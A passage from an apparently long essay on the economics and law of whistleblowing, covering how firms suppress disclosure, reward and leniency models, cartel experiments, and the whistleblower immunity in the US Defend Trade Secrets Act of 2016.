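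Bowen and colleagues found that firms whose employees made allegations were more likely to have unclear internal communication. Banerjee and colleagues see this as some preliminary support for the idea that whistleblowers make managers less open, but unclear communication may instead have been the reason the employees went outside the firm.

A manager can also hide problems from workers. In research by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng, as described by the McCombs School of Business, a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who can either fix it or report it to the authorities. If the reward for reporting is moderate, the manager shares the information and the worker usually fixes the defect. If the reward is very large, the worker would probably report the defect, so the manager keeps it secret, which makes reports rarer and leaves the defect unfixed.

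Suppose a defect will cost the firm $10 million on average if nobody deals with it, a repair costs $2 million, and a report to the regulator costs $40 million. If there is a 20% chance that the worker will report the defect, telling the worker about it so that it can be repaired costs the firm $9.6 million on average, slightly less than doing nothing. If a bigger reward raises the chance to 25%, that cost rises to $11.5 million, so the manager says nothing, and the reward that was meant to produce a few more reports produces none.

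Zheng's example is Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, controlled information about its faulty devices so tightly that employees struggled to see how bad the problems were. The case shows that secrecy inside a firm can prolong a danger, but not that rewards cause secrecy, since Holmes had reason to hide the problems from investors and patients anyway.

### Avoiding evidence and witnesses

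Firms can avoid producing information that employees could disclose. *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* models a manager who chooses how accurately a system will detect defects. A manager who wants to maximise the firm's value chooses a perfectly accurate system if nobody can blow the whistle, but may choose a less accurate one if employees can. If the reward for whistleblowing is large enough, the best system is biased towards bad news when a defect seems unlikely, and towards good news when one seems likely. A bias towards bad news produces frequent false alarms, which presumably leave an employee who sees a warning with weak grounds for reporting it.

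Not testing also restores the excuse that Dye identified. An insider can expose a firm that conceals a test result, but there is nothing to expose if the firm never ran the test. Immunity makes concealed results riskier to hold, so a company that expects its hiring model to fail a bias test has another reason not to run one. A legal duty to test would remove that option, and insiders could then report that the firm had not tested.

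*Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) summarises several other responses that Robert Howse and Ronald Daniels discussed in 1995. Senior managers may reorganise work so that potential whistleblowers do not see signs of wrongdoing, although this makes the firm less efficient. Managers may also encourage junior staff to acquire skills useful only in that firm or industry, so that losing the job would cost them more.

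A firm could also pay employees to stay silent. *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2012) models a firm whose top managers want to overstate earnings and whose division heads may have evidence of the plan. A division head is more likely to have this evidence when their own division is doing badly. Paying for silence therefore rewards poor results, so division heads make less effort.

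De Mot and Mungan also suggest that employers may avoid hiring people who might report them. They assume that a firm can break the law undetected if it doesn't hire the worker. Suppose the sanction is $1 million and there is a 30% chance that the worker would report a violation. The expected penalty is then $300,000. A firm that would gain $400,000 by breaking the law will do so whether or not it hires the worker, so it hires only if the worker adds at least $300,000 to its profits. A firm that would gain only $200,000 would obey the law if it hired the worker and give up that gain, so it hires only if the worker adds at least $200,000. Either firm may turn away a productive applicant and then break the law undetected.

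Some reward is still worthwhile in this model, because a very small one causes only the least productive workers to lose their jobs. The best reward is larger for more harmful offences and smaller when the sanction is heavy. De Mot and Mungan find that regulators would do best to tie the reward to the worker's productivity, so that the expected penalty never exceeds what the worker adds to profits. Regulators would probably struggle to measure that contribution.

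De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that direct evidence for their main assumption is hard to find, since employers have good reasons to hide such decisions. They rely on legal scholars' reports that former whistleblowers struggle to find new jobs. This shows that employers avoid people who have already reported someone, but it is much harder to tell from a job application who might do so in future. The assumption that nobody else would notice the violation is also unrealistic for any firm with existing staff. The effect may be strongest for sensitive jobs in small teams.

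### Reporting inside the firm first

Many firms say they would rather hear about problems from their own staff, and business groups have objected that rewards from a regulator encourage employees to bypass the compliance department. British regulators rejected rewards partly for this reason. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, shows that rewards can increase or decrease internal reporting, depending on their size.

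His model has three stages:

1. An employee notices that a crime is imminent or under way, and decides whether to tell an honest compliance department, which would make the crime less profitable.
2. The firm decides whether to commit the crime.
3. If it does, the employee, who has had time to collect better evidence, decides whether to report it to the regulator for a reward.

The employee is also distressed by the harm if the crime goes ahead. The benefit of reporting internally is therefore

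$$(\text{fall in the probability of the crime}) \times (\text{distress avoided} - \text{expected net reward given up})$$

and the employee reports internally if this is at least as large as the personal cost of doing so. If there is no reward, nobody will go to the regulator, so the firm commits the crime whatever the compliance department does. The first factor is then zero, and an internal report is pointless. With a moderate reward, the firm has something to fear and the compliance department can tip the balance. With a very large reward, the employee would lose too much money by preventing the crime.

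Iwasaki gives a numerical example in which the crime does harm of 120, of which the employee feels 12, and the sanction is 50. The firm's gain can be anything up to 100, or up to 50 if the compliance department has stepped in. Reporting costs the employee up to 15 internally and up to 13 externally. With these figures, the model gives the following results:

| Reward | Chance of a report to the regulator if the crime happens | Chance of an internal report | Chance of the crime |
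|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 38% | 14% | 78% |
| 10 | 77% | 21% | 53% |
| 13 | 100% | 18% | 41% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 46% |
| 18.5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Internal reporting is most common at a reward of about 10, but the best reward for society is 13 because the extra deterrence from external reports outweighs the small loss of internal ones. Above 13, every employee would already go to the regulator, so a larger reward only discourages internal reports, and crime increases.

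Immunity without a reward should avoid this drawback. In the model, employees bypass the compliance department because they would lose a reward if the crime were prevented. An employee with immunity but no prospect of payment loses nothing by reporting internally. If some employees would report externally for moral reasons once they were safe from a lawsuit, the firm would face a greater risk of disclosure and have more reason to act on internal warnings.

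Most people who report to the authorities have told their employer first. Iwasaki cites a survey in which 96 of 107 employees who filed lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 2007 and 2010 had first raised their concerns internally. In Kesselheim and colleagues' study of drug industry whistleblowers, 18 of the 22 who had worked for the company they sued had done the same. About 83% of the employees who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had either reported internally or understood that their supervisors or compliance departments already knew.

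All of these people could hope for a reward, so rewards do not stop all internal reporting. The figures cannot show how many more people would have reported internally without a possible reward. They also leave out everyone who had no reason to go further because their employer fixed the problem, and that group could be large. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, had access to nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms.

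The model generously assumes that a firm's compliance department is honest. An employee of the baby food company Beech-Nut warned it that a supplier was probably passing off sugar syrup as apple concentrate. At that point only the supplier was at fault, and Beech-Nut could have switched to another. It kept buying the concentrate and selling the product as pure juice, and the employee reported this externally. At Pfizer, an employee objected internally to the illegal marketing of a drug, but the company continued. His lawsuit contributed to a $2.3 billion settlement, of which he received about $51.5 million. Where managers ignore such warnings, the main effect of reporting internally is to identify the employee as someone to watch.

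### Evidence that firms change their conduct

Several field studies have tested whether firms behave better when disclosure becomes more likely. They examine actual complaints, rewards and leaks, so they provide only indirect evidence about immunity.

Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used federal records from 2003 to 2010 to identify 317 listed companies where an employee had complained of retaliation for whistleblowing, and compared them with similar companies. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly more at the companies with complaints, and the effect lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

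According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, these companies had been much more likely than others to misreport beforehand. That suggests many of the allegations had substance, but some of the improvement might have happened anyway, as unusually bad accounts returned to normal. The sample leaves out whistleblowers who did not file a retaliation complaint. These firms also knew that an insider had gone to the authorities, so the results provide little evidence about firms that only feared it.

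Berger and Lee studied that fear in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* The Act's rewards applied to all listed US firms at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group, but they found one in state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own False Claims Acts covering financial fraud. If the pension fund of one of these states owned shares in a company, accounting fraud at that company could count as fraud against the state, and a whistleblower could claim a reward. Those companies already faced paid whistleblowers, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them.

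The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly exposed firms relative to the others. It had also fallen by 11.5% when firms became exposed to the earlier state laws, and by more where those laws offered whistleblowers more money. This estimate, the F-score, predicts manipulation from a company's accounts and does not count proven frauds, so it would also fall if managers learned to manipulate their accounts in less recognisable ways.

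Berger and Lee multiply the middle of their range, 17%, by an estimate that 11.2% of large listed firms commit fraud, and conclude that the provision prevents fraud at 1.9% of such firms. This figure is rough because it assumes that actual fraud fell by the same proportion as the score. They did not measure the costs of the provision.

Investors seem to have expected the benefits to exceed those costs. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, compared share returns around 21 events connected with the provisions and found that US firms did significantly better than foreign firms that the rules did not cover. Other American news on those dates could have affected the comparison, and firms where internal coordination matters most could have lost value despite the average gain.

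The clearest case of a sudden change in the risk of disclosure comes from banking. In 2002 Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied confidential customer records. He later sold the German customers' records to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The public learned of the leak on 14 February 2008, when German police raided the home of a prominent executive. Johannesen and Stolper know of no earlier leak from a bank in a tax haven (*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, 2017), so customers and bankers had probably given the risk little thought.

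Deposits by foreign households and firms in tax havens fell by more than 10% in that quarter relative to deposits in other financial centres. Deposits between banks did not fall similarly, which makes the financial crisis a less likely explanation. Johannesen and Stolper also examined 46 listed Swiss banks that later admitted helping Americans to evade tax or settled with US prosecutors. Their shares lost 2.2% over four days, after allowing for general market movements. The loss was 6.1% at banks that US prosecutors later investigated and 1.2% at those that came forward voluntarily. Shares in Swiss banks with no known role in tax evasion lost nothing.

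Twelve later leaks and releases of customer data, including the Panama Papers, had much smaller effects. Johannesen and Stolper infer that people began to take the risk into account after the first leak and learned little from later ones. Tax evasion may have fallen by less than deposits did, because some customers could have moved their money into other hidden assets.

These studies are strong evidence that firms and their customers respond to the risk of disclosure. The deterrence condition implies that immunity would produce the same response if it raised the true-report rate by as much as a reward does. But Dodd-Frank offered large payments together with protection from retaliation, and Kieber sold his data for millions, so these cases don't show how much the risk to a firm rises when its employees gain only protection from lawsuits.

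Field evidence also shows that some firms respond by moving employees who are likely to know about wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) studied employment records from 2005 to 2015 for 2,615 companies with headquarters outside the United States and operations inside it. The Dodd-Frank programme covered the 965 companies that had registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the other 1,650 served as a comparison. Accountants are well placed to notice fraud, and American officials can more easily question those who work in the United States.

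After the programme began, the registered companies reduced their American accounting staff by 7.0% more than the others did. Their sales and other staff in the United States did not change significantly. They hired fewer accountants there and more abroad. They tried to keep the American accountants they already had, especially senior ones, perhaps because an accountant who knows the company's secrets is more dangerous to it if dismissed. The reductions were larger at companies with more exposure to corruption and at those from countries that cooperate less with American regulators.

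The registered companies also employed far more American accountants from the start, about 26 on average compared with two, so their accounting employment may have been on a different trend anyway. Other parts of Dodd-Frank took effect around the same time. Still, ordinary cost-cutting does not easily explain why these companies had fewer new accountants while they retained senior ones and their business was unchanged.

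Lin and colleagues also found signs that these companies' financial reporting got worse, whereas Berger and Lee found an improvement among US firms. The two results are compatible, because a company headquartered in the United States has to do most of its accounting there, so obeying the law may be the cheapest way to reduce the risk, while a multinational can move the work. Software companies may have even more freedom, since they can remove an engineer's access to a model's test results without moving anyone.

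## Immunity for insiders who took part

A firm can hide test results from most of its staff, but not from the people who wrote the code or approved the release. These insiders know the most, but revealing it may get them punished for their own part. Disclosure immunity does little for them because it covers only the disclosure. An engineer who falsified a bias test could lawfully give an official the true results and still be prosecuted for the falsification, a risk that leniency reduces.

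For a complicit insider, the term $s$ in the reporting rule is the punishment that a report adds. Suppose the full punishment is \$300,000 and officials have a 20% chance of finding out without a report, so silence costs \$60,000 on average. Reporting without leniency costs \$300,000, so $s$ is \$240,000. If officials halve the punishment for insiders who report, $s$ is still \$90,000. Reporting costs less than silence only if officials waive more than 80% of the punishment.

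### What leniency costs

Leniency also makes it less risky to take part in the first place. Suppose it raises the chance of detection from $d_0$ to $d_1$, and offenders then pay on average a share $\lambda$ of the full punishment. The expected punishment rises only if

$$\lambda d_1 > d_0$$

If the chance of detection rises from 20% to 50% and detected offenders receive half the full penalty on average, the expected penalty rises from 20% to 25% of the full penalty. If the chance of detection rises only to 30%, the expected penalty falls to 15%.

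A modest reduction in punishment can avoid this loss when people offend alone. In the 2008 survey *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo credits Kaplow and Shavell with showing that lower sanctions for people who confess save enforcement costs, because officials have fewer offenders to find. In the example, the engineer would confess if doing so reduced the punishment to just under \$60,000, and the expected punishment would stay almost the same.

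### Betrayal and blackmail in a cartel

Spagnolo argues that groups of offenders are more vulnerable than lone offenders because their members learn about one another's offences and no court will enforce their agreement. A cartel, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, survives only if joining is profitable and keeping to the agreement is more profitable than cheating. Leniency can therefore break up a cartel by making cheating more profitable.

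Suppose two firms would each earn 20 by competing and 30 over the life of a cartel. A firm that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns 29, because it makes a large profit now but loses the later cartel profits. The fine is 20, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel by itself.

| A firm's choice | Without leniency | With leniency for the first to report |
|---|---|---|
| Compete honestly | 20 | 20 |
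| Keep to the cartel price | 28 | 28 |
| Undercut and say nothing | 27 | 27 |
| Undercut and report first | 9 | 29 |

Without leniency, each firm does best by keeping to the agreement, but leniency makes it more profitable to cheat and report. Each firm also knows that the other has the same incentive, so the cartel can fail even though joining it would still be profitable if the firms could trust each other. Any fine above 10 makes cheating and reporting worthwhile under leniency, whereas without leniency the fine would have to exceed 100 to make the cartel unprofitable.

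Spagnolo favours giving relief only to the first member who reports. If members who reported later also escaped the fine, they would lose less when someone else reported first, so they would have less reason to report quickly.

The possibility of reporting can also help a group keep to its deal. Suppose the two firms meet only once, in a public tender for several contracts. They earn 10 each by competing and 18 each by sharing out the contracts at high prices. A firm that breaks the deal wins every contract and earns 24, while its partner earns nothing. If anyone reports the deal, officials rerun the tender and each firm earns 10. The fine and the chance of discovery are as before.

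Without leniency, a firm earns 22 from cheating, after the expected fine, and 16 from keeping the deal. The victim won't report the cheat because it would have to pay a fine of 20, so the firms have no reason to trust each other. With leniency, the victim can report without being fined, which leaves the cheat with 10 from the new tender and a fine of 20. The cheat could avoid the fine by reporting first, but it would still lose the contracts and earn only 10. Both firms now do best by keeping the deal, so leniency has made the conspiracy possible.

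A reward removes this side effect. If the first firm to report also received its partner's fine, it would gain 30 by reporting, and neither firm could trust the other's promise to stay silent. Spagnolo describes a similar danger in one-off bribery, where the person who delivers first can threaten to report a partner who does not deliver in return.

### Cartels in the laboratory

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues tested these incentives on 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of participants played competing firms and could form a cartel by discussing prices. A successful cartel added 80 points to each firm's profit per round. The fine was 200 points, and the authority discovered 10% of unreported cartels each round.

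| Rules | Rounds in which a pair had a cartel | Members who secretly reported when they undercut the agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| No law against cartels | 96.1% | Not possible |
| Fines only | 58.3% | 0.2% |
| Fines, with leniency for a lone reporter | 26.4% | 70.4% |
| The same, plus the partner's fine as a reward | 23.0% | 90.5% |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels, but average prices were no lower than with no law, partly because the surviving cartels were more stable. Only the reward brought prices down to the competitive level. Under fines alone, 29% of members whose partner had cheated reported the cartel, even though they had to pay the fine too. People may therefore carry out a threat to report even at their own expense.

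In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found that a high fine combined with leniency strongly deterred cartels, even when the authority could not discover them by itself. Participants mainly feared that their partners would report them.

That fear may be weaker among people who can talk freely. Participants in the earlier experiment could exchange only price proposals. *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) cites two later studies that allowed open conversation and found that leniency deterred cartels no better than ordinary enforcement. Real conspirators can usually talk, so the large effects in the table may overstate what leniency achieves in practice.

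### Getting the best evidence from an accomplice

An accomplice who comes forward may still hold back the most useful evidence. Piccolo and Immordino (2012), in *Optimal Accomplice-Witnesses Regulation under Asymmetric Information*, model a crime boss and a subordinate who knows how strong the evidence against the boss is. The boss takes revenge if acquitted, so the relief offered to the subordinate must make up for that risk.

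Suppose the subordinate loses 100 to revenge if the boss is not convicted. With strong evidence, the court convicts the boss 80% of the time, so the subordinate's expected loss is 20. With weak evidence, it convicts 40% of the time, so the expected loss is 60. If lawmakers offer just enough relief to offset the expected loss in each case, a subordinate with strong evidence can pretend it is weak and receive 60. The court might then convict the boss 60% of the time, so the subordinate would expect to lose 40 and gain 20 overall.

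To learn everything an accomplice knows, lawmakers have to add a bonus of 20 for strong evidence. But a subordinate who expects a bonus will take part in the crime for less pay, which makes crime more profitable for the boss. Piccolo and Immordino conclude that lawmakers should turn away accomplices whose evidence falls below a minimum standard, and let the others keep some information to themselves. Both measures reduce what an accomplice can gain by pretending.

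The model is about organised crime, but an engineer has a similar advantage over an official if only the engineer knows what deleted test logs would prove.

### Sharing relief between employee and firm

If only the employee gets relief, the firm has a reason to buy the employee's silence. In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) model an employee who gains by doing something harmful, such as skipping time-consuming safety rules. The employer can prevent this through the employment contract or let it happen. The employee can confess before any accident occurs, and officials audit some of the firms that have accidents.

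Suppose a violation has a 20% chance of ending in a conviction, which would cost the firm \$900,000 and the employee \$100,000. Without leniency, a firm that tolerates the violation expects to lose \$180,000. Now suppose the employee can confess and go free. To keep the employee quiet, the firm has to promise to pay the \$100,000 if there is a conviction, which raises its expected loss to \$200,000. It will make that promise if a confession would cost it the full \$900,000. If officials reduce the firm's penalty after a confession to \$200,000, the firm no longer gains from keeping the employee quiet.

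Tolerating the violation now costs the firm \$200,000 instead of \$180,000, so more firms will prevent violations and officials will need fewer audits. Angelucci and Han find that if employees are indifferent to risk, the best policy is full relief for the employee and partial relief for the firm. Full relief makes the harmful act more tempting to employees, but it also gives the firm more reason to stop them.

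If the firm reports the employee, the recommended policy grants the firm partial relief and punishes the employee fully. This gives the employee a reason to confess first. Existing schemes often weaken that incentive by protecting the staff of a company that reports itself.

### When another authority can still prosecute

Leniency from one authority can be worthless if reporting exposes the insider to punishment by another. Suppose an engineer faces a punishment of 100 from one agency and 80 from a second, and there is a 20% chance that both will discover the offence. The expected punishment for staying silent is 36. If only the first agency offers leniency, an engineer who confesses still faces the second agency's punishment of 80.

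Luz and Spagnolo (2017), in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing*, examine this problem in public procurement, where firms that rig bids often bribe officials as well. In the United States, a leniency agreement binds only the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. Other federal and state prosecutors can still charge the person who reported, and the department's Criminal Division, which handles corruption, requires a separate agreement. A manager who reports a cartel could therefore go to prison for the bribes that supported it. Luz and Spagnolo warn that this risk may stabilise a cartel, because its members can use the threat of prosecution to deter each other from reporting.

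They propose a "one-stop point" where people could report several offences at once and receive leniency for all of them. Without such coordination, they think rewards for insiders who took no part may be more effective.

Private lawsuits can leave a similar gap in immunity. The truck maker MAN was the first member of a European cartel to apply for leniency and escaped all fines, but according to Brisset and Peterlé it still faces damages awards of millions of euros in Spain. Brisset and Peterlé tested the effect of such claims on 118 participants in France, who played in pairs and could chat freely. Leniency always covered the fine, but the rules for compensating victims varied.

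| Who pays the reporter's share of the damages | How often cartel members reported when they could | Rounds in which a pair had a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no damages claims) | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| The reporter | 11.0% | 48.3% |
| The other member | 13.0% | 59.2% |
| A public fund | 17.9% | 35.0% |

When participants who reported a cartel had to pay damages, they reported about a third as often, and cartels became more common. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that participants trusted each other more because betrayal had become less attractive. But making the other member pay the damages instead should have restored the temptation to report, and it barely did. The sample was small, and the differences in reporting were statistically significant only in some tests. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues had found that damages claims reduced the number of cartels when participants could discuss only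 prices. The evidence that gaps in immunity discourage reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they encourage new cartels.

### From cartels to product teams

Many product failures involve no conspiracy. One engineer chooses poor training data, another skips a test to meet a deadline, and a manager approves the release without reading the results. They never agreed to break the law together, so there is no agreement for leniency to undermine. Leniency then has only the benefits it has for lone offenders, including the chance to repair the damage early. Angelucci and Han's model fits such cases better than the cartel models do, since it assumes only an employee who cuts corners and a firm that could have prevented it.

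Limiting relief to the first person who reports also suits product teams less well than cartels. One cartel member can often prove the whole offence, but establishing why a hiring model discriminates may take several people's accounts. A race to report could encourage people to accuse colleagues before checking the facts.

Careless employees may not know whether they have committed an offence, so an uncertain promise of leniency is unlikely to reassure them. American officials received about one application a year under a 1978 cartel leniency programme that left much to their discretion. The rate rose more than tenfold after a 1993 revision made leniency automatic for the first firm to report an undetected cartel, although penalties also increased in those years.

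The cartel models apply again when a team agrees to hide a failed test, because each member can then expose the others. Leniency for whoever reports first could persuade a member to come forward.

Unlike a cartel, a product team has trust worth protecting, because its members need it to do honest work. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, studied how protecting whistleblowers affects trust in an experiment with 147 students in Hamburg. A manager could embezzle money from a third party, and an employee could report it. The manager then chose either to entrust money to the employee, which tripled its value, or to take some of the employee's money. "Immunity" meant that the manager could take nothing from an employee who had reported, whether truthfully or not. With anonymity, the manager learned of a report only after making this choice.

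| Protection | Reported real embezzlement | Reported falsely | Managers who embezzled | Managers who entrusted money to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 17% |

Immunity reduced embezzlement but more than doubled false reports. It significantly reduced managers' trust in employees only when combined with anonymity. Wallmeier and Promann think trust fell because managers had taken silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty, and lost that sign when nearly all embezzlement stopped. However, employees who stayed silent did not repay managers' trust more often.

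These employees had done nothing wrong, and their "immunity" was a guarantee against lost income, so the study does not test leniency. A complicit engineer would probably have less reason to lie, because a report that leads to leniency usually includes a confession.

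## Trade secrets and disclosure in confidence

An insider who reports a violation often has to hand over documents or code that the employer regards as a trade secret. Since 2016, US law has let insiders disclose this material in confidence to officials and lawyers, but not to researchers or journalists.

### Why the law protects secrets

Information costs far more to produce than to copy. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm for matching passengers with drivers. An employee could download the algorithm and take it to a competitor. Suppose it costs \$10 million to develop and would earn \$15 million if the company alone had it, but only \$6 million if competitors copied it. If the chance of copying is above 56%, the company expects to lose money and won't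 develop the algorithm. The company relies on trade secret law to keep that chance low.

Buccafusco and colleagues credit the law professor Mark Lemley with the argument that when firms can rely on the courts to protect their secrets, they spend less on guarding them and share them more freely with employees and business partners. Without that protection, firms would probably share secrets with fewer people, leaving fewer insiders who could report problems.

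Trade secret law prohibits people from acquiring a secret by improper means or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence. But anyone may discover the same thing independently or work it out from the finished product. A researcher who infers from a hiring model's outputs how it treats older applicants has not misappropriated a secret, whereas an engineer who gives the researcher the code probably has. The drawback of this protection is that other people cannot learn from the work. The patent office typically publishes applications after 18 months, but a firm can keep a trade secret indefinitely.

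Almost no empirical research shows whether the benefits exceed the costs, partly because researchers cannot study information that firms keep hidden.

### Why harmful secrets are hard to pick out

Trade secrecy gives the same protection to firms with something to hide. Merck gave the US Food and Drug Administration data that signalled the heart risks of its drug Vioxx several years before lawsuits exposed them. Trade secrecy kept the data from independent researchers, which may have led to tens of thousands of deaths. Companies that frack for gas have refused to name the chemicals they use, even to medical staff treating accident victims. A California appeals court refused to let a defendant who could face the death penalty see the source code of software used to link his DNA to a crime scene.

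Trade secret law tests for secrecy, reasonable care and value, but these tests show only that secrecy is worth something to the firm. A fair hiring model and a biased one both pass, although ideally the law would protect useful secrets and expose harmful ones.

Charging firms for protection would not separate those with harmless secrets from those with harmful ones either. Suppose each secret costs \$1 million to register. A firm whose fair model gives it a \$3 million advantage will pay, and so will a firm that would lose \$20 million if the public learned that its model was biased. The fee deters only firms whose secrets are worth less than \$1 million to them, whether or not those secrets are harmful.

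Someone therefore has to examine each secret. Patent examiners have an easier task, because they can judge whether an invention is new from the application and earlier patents, while experts may need months of tests to establish whether a model discriminates. Few judges have the necessary skills, and agencies usually lack the time. Buccafusco and colleagues found that the Federal Trade Commission had ten people to handle more than 1,500 records requests a year, or about 150 each. The patent office has more than 8,000 examiners, who receive roughly 70 applications each.

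Wider scrutiny by outside experts would help, but a trade secret loses its secrecy once enough people have examined it. Buccafusco and colleagues call this an information paradox. An insider can ease the problem by telling an official which of the many secrets to examine, and perhaps which part of the code to test first.

### Menell's proposal

Before 2016, US courts sometimes excused people who disclosed a trade secret in the public interest. The outcome depended on the nature of the information, how the person had obtained it and why they disclosed it, so an insider could not predict the ruling. Companies had also begun to sue whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking nondisclosure agreements. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, described the problem and a solution in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

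Menell (2017), in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, proposed *sealed disclosure*, in which the information goes only to a "trusted intermediary" who has to keep it secret, such as an official, a lawyer or a court under seal. A federal official who reveals a trade secret without authorization must be dismissed and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Lawyers have a professional duty to protect their clients' confidences. Government agencies already hold secret drug data and unpublished patent applications, and Katyal adds that a firm could seek compensation under the Constitution if the government failed to protect its secret.

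An invented example shows why sealed disclosure is attractive. Suppose a secret is worth \$50 million, and there is a 1% chance that a sealed disclosure will leak and destroy its value. The expected cost is \$0.5 million. Suppose a report is 69% likely to be true, as in the earlier example with a false-report rate of 3%. If acting on a true report averts \$5 million of harm, the expected benefit is \$3.45 million, almost seven times the cost. Publishing the secret would bring the same benefit but cost \$50 million.

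Sealed disclosure would still be worthwhile if only a little over 10% of reports were true, or if the chance of a leak were as high as 6.8%. Publication would be worthwhile only if a true report averted more than \$72 million of harm. Sealing therefore makes false reports much less costly, although the example leaves out the time officials and firms spend on investigations.

The \$50 million is the secret's value to the firm, which may exceed its value to society. If the report is true, some of that value may come from hiding the violation, and the public loses nothing when that part disappears. Competitors and customers would also gain if the algorithm could be copied. But the figure excludes the harm done if the firm's loss leads others to stop investing in similar work.

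### What the 2016 Act allows

In the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Congress adopted Menell's idea from an earlier draft of his 2017 article. The immunity is in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* reproduces.

The Act gives any "individual", employee or not, immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. An organisation, such as an auditing firm, apparently has no immunity of its own.

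The insider may disclose the trade secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official. Foreign regulators are not among the permitted recipients.

The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." Because suspicion is enough, an insider who makes an honest mistake keeps the immunity. Katyal thinks the Act's main virtue is that it covers violations of any law, whereas the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. An engineer could use it to report age discrimination or deceptive claims to consumers. The word "solely" may cause trouble because many insiders have both a moral motive and a grudge, and an employer could argue that the grudge was another purpose.

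An insider may include the secret in a complaint or other court document filed under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may also give the secret to their attorney and use it in the case, if they file any documents containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only by court order.

**What employers must tell people.** An employer must give notice of the immunity in any contract about confidential information that it signs or updates with an employee, contractor or consultant after May 11, 2016. The contract can just refer to a separate policy on reporting violations, so an insider who never opens that policy may not learn that the immunity exists. The penalty for giving no notice is mild. The employer can still sue, but it cannot recover attorney fees or exemplary damages (an extra sum meant to punish) from the person it failed to notify.

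### When the employer sues anyway

The first reported ruling on the immunity went against the insider. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents and a laptop from its offices in September 2016, after the company's lawyers interviewed him about its claims practices. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his own lawyer, partly to find out whether Unum was complying with a regulatory settlement, and Unum sued him.

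A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it could not yet tell which documents Loftus had taken or whether he meant to use them only to investigate a violation. It also ordered him and his lawyer to hand over every document and destroy their copies, and barred him from giving the material to anyone else without permission.

In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell argued that the court was wrong to treat the immunity as an ordinary defence, which a defendant has to prove at their own expense, because its purpose was to spare insiders the lawsuit. He thinks that once an employee swears that a disclosure was confidential and made solely to report or investigate a violation, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. Kitts (2016), in *Defend Trade Secrets Act litigation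 in federal courts*, sided with the court, although he writes as an adviser to whistleblowers. He thought courts could almost never decide the immunity defence at such an early stage, and saw no reason for Loftus to remove so many documents.

The disagreement affects how many people report. In the earlier example, an insider had a 30% chance of losing \$400,000 in a lawsuit, and full immunity raised the true-report rate from 36% to 60%. Suppose the employer is still as likely to sue under the immunity, and the insider always wins but spends \$200,000 on lawyers first. The expected liability is then \$60,000, and the true-report rate rises to 48%. If courts dismiss such cases early, after \$40,000 in legal fees, the rate rises to 58%.

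Later rulings have been more favorable to insiders. In *Christian v. Lannett*, a woman sued her former employer for discrimination after keeping her work laptop. When the company asked for relevant documents, her lawyer produced more than 22,000 pages, and the company accused her of misappropriating trade secrets. The court dismissed that claim. The company had offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyer meant to show its secrets to anyone else. According to Mintz's *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time* (2018), this was the first successful use of the immunity. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) concludes that the immunity is easier to invoke after suing, because the suspected violation is then clear.

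However, an insider does not always have to sue first. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (N.D. Ohio 2021), a man had downloaded FirstEnergy's files through a shared workspace at his former employer and given them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. FirstEnergy and the former employer both sued him, and he claimed immunity. The court held, without a trial, that the companies had failed to state a claim. His position was stronger than Loftus's because the files had already reached a regulator.

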